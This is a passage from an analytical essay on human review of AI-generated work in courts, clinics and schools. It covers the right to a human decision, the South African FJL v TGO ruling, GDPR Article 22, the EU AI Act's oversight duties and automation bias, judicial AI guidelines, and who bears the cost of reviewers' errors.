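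Penda's clinicians seem to have learned something useful from the model's alerts. At the start of the study, the model's first check of a visit produced a red alert 45% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 35% for clinicians who could see the alerts, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes in ways that triggered fewer alerts, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

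Practice alone can't explain the difference between Penda and the colonoscopies, because the colonoscopy doctors also did the whole procedure themselves. Timing may matter, since the marks on the video appeared while those doctors were still looking, whereas Penda's clinicians had to commit themselves before the model responded. If so, a nurse who starts from a finished draft is in a worse position than either group.

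A clinic could check whether a nurse's replies are getting worse by withholding the model's draft for a random one in twenty messages and having her write the reply herself. A colleague could compare these replies over the years, and writing them would keep her in practice. At the New York health system, where clinicians took a median of 24 seconds longer without a draft, this would add about a second per message on average.

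## Must a human decide, and who answers for errors?

Warnings, confidence signals and planted errors are all meant to help reviewers reduce errors. But many judges and some lawmakers want a person to decide because they think people have a right to a human decision, even where a machine would be right more often. Accuracy figures can't settle whether people have this right, but they do show how many more errors it might lead to.

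### The argument over a human decision

The case for a right to a human decision is strongest in court. A judge can take away people's wages, children or freedom without their consent, and many people feel that anyone facing such a loss should first get a hearing from someone able to understand what it means. They also deserve to be told the reasons that persuaded the judge. Someone must then answer for the decision, and nobody can discipline a language model or remove it from office. In 2019 the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson added that, in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge may one day stand trial or go through a divorce, so she has some reason to ask how she would want a court to treat her.

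Four Quebec chief judges wrote in a joint press release that judging must remain a deeply human act, which generative AI cannot perform even in part (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026). The province's labour tribunal says in its guidelines that the judge who examined a case is the one who decides it (Tribunal administratif du travail, *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

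Aziz Huq, another American law professor, rejected a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Someone who loses her home through a court's mistake is hardly better off because a human made it, and delay harms people too. The Los Angeles default judgments are a difficulty for anyone who values human decisions for their own sake, because the debtors who wrongly lost did get a human decision, from staff who had only minutes for each file.

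A clerk who signs the model's decision without checking it satisfies neither side. Nobody has thought about the debtor's case, and the decision is as likely to be wrong as if the model had made it alone, even though it carries the clerk's name.

The right to a human decision probably matters less where people are free to reject the answer. The patient who asked about ibuprofen can ignore the reply or ask a pharmacist, and most patients would presumably care more about getting a correct answer than about getting it from a human. Grades fall somewhere in between. A student can't refuse a final mark, but the pupils in Washington state who wanted their teacher to see their jokes cared as much about having her read their work as about getting a fair score.

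A harder case is the judge who decides first and then has a model write the reasons, as Rodriguez sometimes does. The decision is clearly the judge's own, but she loses the discipline of writing out her reasons. Judges who rely on clerks face the same problem, though a good clerk who can't make the argument work will tell the judge. People who agree that a human must decide can still disagree about whether a human must also write the reasons.

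### *FJL v TGO*: the right order for invented reasons

*FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa case in which Ingrid Opperman listed an acting judge's errors, began as a dispute over school fees. A wealthy divorced father had stopped paying for his two children's private school and wanted to move them to a public one. The acting judge ordered that the children stay, and in March 2026 made that order enforceable while the father tried to appeal. The March ruling contained the invented case and the false citations.

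All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two thought it correct and declined to discuss AI. Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about what the errors meant for the parties.

Opperman distinguished between using AI as an assistant and using it as a decision-maker. She found that judges in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States may generally use AI for research, summaries, editing and help with drafting if they verify the output. She found no case in which a judge had openly handed over the reasoning or the outcome. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the ruling infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. The title of a commentary by the law firm Webber Wentzel, *The right to a human judge*, goes further than the case does, because Opperman was one of three judges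 and her view depended on facts she did not find.

Her line is also hard to apply. In August 2026 another South African judge had to decide whether a bank had credited a man's payments on a Mercedes. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the man's records with the bank's, checked the result and disclosed all this in the ruling. ChatGPT was only assisting, but the reconciliation dealt with the main factual dispute. The disclosure at least let the man's side check the calculations.

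Because of the acting judge's errors, Opperman decided the matter again using real law, and she reached the same result. India's Supreme Court is stricter. In a July 2026 ruling that she quotes, it declared that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents didn't affect the outcome, and that courts must set it aside.

The Indian rule gives courts a strong reason to check, but it can harm an innocent party. In the South African case, cancelling the March ruling would have suspended the order that kept the children in their school, midway through the school year. The father had helped to cause the crisis by not paying, and he would have gained from the delay. Opperman's approach seems fairer here, because the appeal court had all the papers and could redo the reasoning. It would work less well in a case that depended on which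 witness the trial judge believed.

### When a human signature does not count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

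The word "solely" seems to let an institution avoid the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance, which said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency used a statistical formula, not a language model, to score how likely people were to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused credit wanted to know how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The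 judges worried about a gap in protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would say it wasn't responsible for the refusal.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a teacher approves a model's grades. But its test suits nominal review, because it depends on how much the person relies on the output rather than on who signed. Reliance is hard to prove, since a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the teacher checked. Planting errors would help here too. If a university's markers caught only five of 50 planted wrong grades, it would struggle to argue that they weren't drawing strongly on the model.

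Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 of the GDPR, but the regulation bars them from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. This protects judicial independence, but litigants then have to rely mainly on appeals in courts, where the argument for a human decision is strongest.

### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. *Article 14*, its provision on human oversight, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

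Few laws name a psychological bias, and it is good that this one does, but awareness of the bias is a weak goal. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people estimated the system's error rate almost correctly and still followed its wrong labels. A supplier might try to meet the awareness duty with an on-screen notice, which would probably do little to help the patient or litigant.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, add that the duty will be hard to enforce and that it falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. Over-reliance depends on design and working conditions, and the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't deal with these adequately. A supplier can't control how many cases a court gives each judge. Another article does require the court or school using the system to assign competent, trained people with authority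 and support, but it sets no minimum time for each output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require a second reader for a draft judgment.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The examples below for courts and schools come from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Education and vocational training*.

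| | High-risk | Not high-risk, or exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Drafting a judgment or its reasoning; suggesting how the law applies to a case | Transcribing hearings; building a timeline from the evidence; polishing a judge's own text |
| Schools | Proposing grades that count towards a final mark; progress reports that teachers use in setting one | Language apps that students choose to use; averaging marks; flagging a teacher's inconsistent marking |
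| Medicine | AI in medical devices that need outside assessment under EU product law; emergency triage | Most purely administrative software |

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by promising that a judge will approve each draft. Human oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk, so it can't also be a reason for exemption, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. The European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that such guidelines are not binding, though national authorities are expected to follow them.

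The exemptions favour having the person work first. A tool that writes a judge's draft is high-risk, but one that compares her finished draft with the file and lists factual questions she may have missed can be exempt, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. This resembles the arrangement at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, so the Act gives suppliers a reason to build a kind of tool supported by some of the better evidence. The Act's treatment of timelines is less convincing, because a timeline that leaves out one phone call could change what a judge believes happened, and Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee the tool that made it.

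None of these oversight duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for courts and schools were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. The rules for AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing. The amendment also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff, including reviewers, understand AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

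### Rules for judges, and who checks them

Most rules for judges require a human to decide. They differ on whether a model may write the reasons for the decision, and hardly any provide for checking what judges actually do.

| Rules | May a model draft a judge's reasons? | Status | Who checks compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quebec, 2026 | No | Recommendations | Nobody routinely |
| US federal courts, 2025 | Not ruled out, if the judge verifies the text and decides | Interim guidance | Nobody nationally |
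| California, 2025 | Not ruled out, with similar conditions | Binding for staff, advisory for judging | Each court, under its own policy |
| China, 2022 | Yes, as an aid | Policy of the top court | In one province, software compares judges' sentences with its predictions |
| South Africa | No national rules yet | Draft policy | Appeal courts and disciplinary bodies, after a complaint |

Quebec's guidelines are the strictest. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that judges may not use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft those parts of a ruling. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in specified sources. Rodriguez's method of deciding first and drafting with a tool would break these rules.

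Judges may in principle use AI tools to polish their prose, but apparently not their draft judgments. The guidelines tell them not to give those drafts to AI tools, and the courts have no approved tool of their own.

Quebec judges also don't have to disclose that they used AI. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee rightly objects that this leaves lawyers to discover it by looking up every citation. She would prefer a disclaimer, so that lawyers know when to look closely. A strict ban without disclosure may also make AI use harder to detect, because a judge who breaks the rules has a reason to hide it. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that several judges were already using such tools on their own by 2024, without oversight from the court.

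Lee also thinks that a ruling written with AI would probably fail the test that Canada's Supreme Court set in *Cojocaru*, a 2013 medical negligence case. This seems to overestimate how strict the test is. The trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the winning side's submissions, and the Supreme Court still presumed that he had thought about the case for himself. To rebut that presumption, a litigant has to show that a reasonable person would conclude otherwise. If copying on that scale didn't rebut it, a ruling that a judge edits from a model's draft is unlikely to fail the test unless the draft contains obvious inventions.

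A Quebec judge annulled an arbitration award in April because it cited obviously invented precedents, according to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*. The judge held that an arbitrator can't delegate the decision to anyone, let alone a language model. A South African court let an award stand even though the arbitrator had a trainee draft it, because the court was satisfied that he had used his own judgment. Both courts asked whether the arbitrator had done the thinking. An arbitrator who deleted the false citations but kept the model's reasoning would leave much less evidence of having delegated the decision.

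The American federal guidance covers verification and delegation, and also urges extreme caution in using AI on novel legal questions, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. It holds people accountable for approving the use of AI as well as for using it. Because incidents are not tracked nationally, the courts' central office cannot reliably tell whether judges follow this advice.

California's rule is firmer, but mostly for work other than judging. Since September 2025, a court that allows generative AI has had to adopt a policy that, among other things, requires users to take reasonable steps to verify the output. The rule binds court staff, and judges when they do administrative work. When judges decide cases, a separate advisory standard applies. Judicial independence is the obvious reason for the difference, but it means that a judge who decides a case without checking the output goes against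 advice and does not break this rule. Neither the rule nor the standard sets up an audit of rulings.

China's Supreme People's Court set a rule in 2022 that AI may only assist judges. Its president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Judges are free to ignore the software's suggestions. But the University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's criminal courts, describes a platform in Jiangsu province that predicts sentences and warns judges whose sentences differ too much from its prediction. The platform appears to be an older kind of prediction software, not a language model. Its warning is the only routine check in the table that looks at individual decisions, and it checks whether the judge agrees with the software. Judges who want to avoid warnings therefore have a reason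 to follow the prediction, even though official policy limits AI to assisting them.

Courts have paid more attention to lawyers' use of AI than to their own staff's. Canadian Lawyer counted 21 Canadian courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants, but only three with rules for law clerks. The known American failures suggest that clerks and interns need rules at least as much as lawyers do.

### Clinics and schools

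Medical rules tend to treat review as a reason to relax some other safeguard. Since January 2025, a California law has required clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. Clinics can omit the label if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is sensible if the professional checks the message carefully, but a patient whose message was only skimmed gets neither the warning nor a proper review.

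Ofqual, England's exams regulator, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work for the qualifications it regulates. Like most rules that require a person, this one is easier to enforce when nobody looked at the work than when somebody looked only briefly.

### Who pays for an error

A reviewer has more reason to check a model's output if someone is likely to find her mistakes and she will face consequences for them. Both the chance of discovery and the consequences vary by profession.

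| Output | Who usually finds the error | Cost to the person responsible | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lawyer's filing | The opposing lawyer or the judge | Fines, legal costs, discipline | The client's case may suffer |
| A judge's ruling | The losing side | Withdrawing it, embarrassment, occasionally discipline | Legal fees, and time under a wrong order |
| A clinician's message or note | Another clinician, or nobody | Possibly a malpractice claim, usually insured | Injury or delayed treatment |
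| A grade | The student or her school | Usually nothing | A lost opportunity, or the trouble of an appeal |

Lawyers have the clearest incentive to catch errors, because they control the checking and an opponent is looking for mistakes. In a South African case that Mawson describes, lawyers cited nine cases, only two of which existed. The judge made the attorneys personally pay for the extra hearings and referred them for investigation. Such penalties have not stopped invented citations, and they can be harsh on people without a lawyer. *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025) describes a case in which a Quebec court fined a self-represented man $5,000 over eight hallucinated quotations.

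Judges face fewer penalties for errors. They are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and in the Georgia divorce case the appeals court penalised the lawyer who had apparently written the order, not the judge who signed it. Publicity does matter, because few judges would want to write the letters that Wingate and Neals had to write. Opperman found that acting judges who commit misconduct are usually just not reappointed, which leaves no public finding and lets them go on practising law. She reported the acting judge to the lawyers' regulator because its authority over him continues after his appointment ends.

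The acting judge's errors also harmed the mother's junior lawyer, who had done nothing wrong. The ruling said the lawyer had supplied some of the false references, and lawyers on both sides had to correct the record in the appeal court.

India's rule makes invented precedents more likely to be found, because a losing party who finds one gets a new decision. The father's lawyers in South Africa, by contrast, found a list of errors and still lost. But India's rule rewards only litigants who can afford to check for them, and the winning side bears much of the cost.

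Clinicians can face large claims, but patients seldom bring them. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records in New York from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Suppose again that checking a draft takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, that she catches 60% of errors when she checks, and that the model is wrong 1% of the time. By the earlier formula, a penalty of about $333 makes checking worthwhile if an opponent finds half of the errors she misses, but it must be about $11,000 if only 1.5% of them lead to a claim. Malpractice payments can be far larger than that, but an insurer usually pays them, and many errors injure nobody and so never lead to a claim.

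Students have the weakest protection. A marker who approves a wrong grade normally pays nothing when an appeal succeeds. In Texas, the family or district pays a fee if the appeal fails. Schools would have more reason to check grades if they had to pay for successful appeals, but they might also be more reluctant to correct mistakes.

Heavier penalties for individual reviewers can also backfire. A nurse who fears a lawsuit may check more carefully, but she may also rewrite sound drafts to be safe. Her employer decides how many messages she must answer in an hour and what the software shows her. If the nurse alone answers for the ibuprofen reply, she becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described, and the clinic has little reason to change either. Making the clinic liable as well gives it more reason to allow more time per message and add the blood test to the screen.
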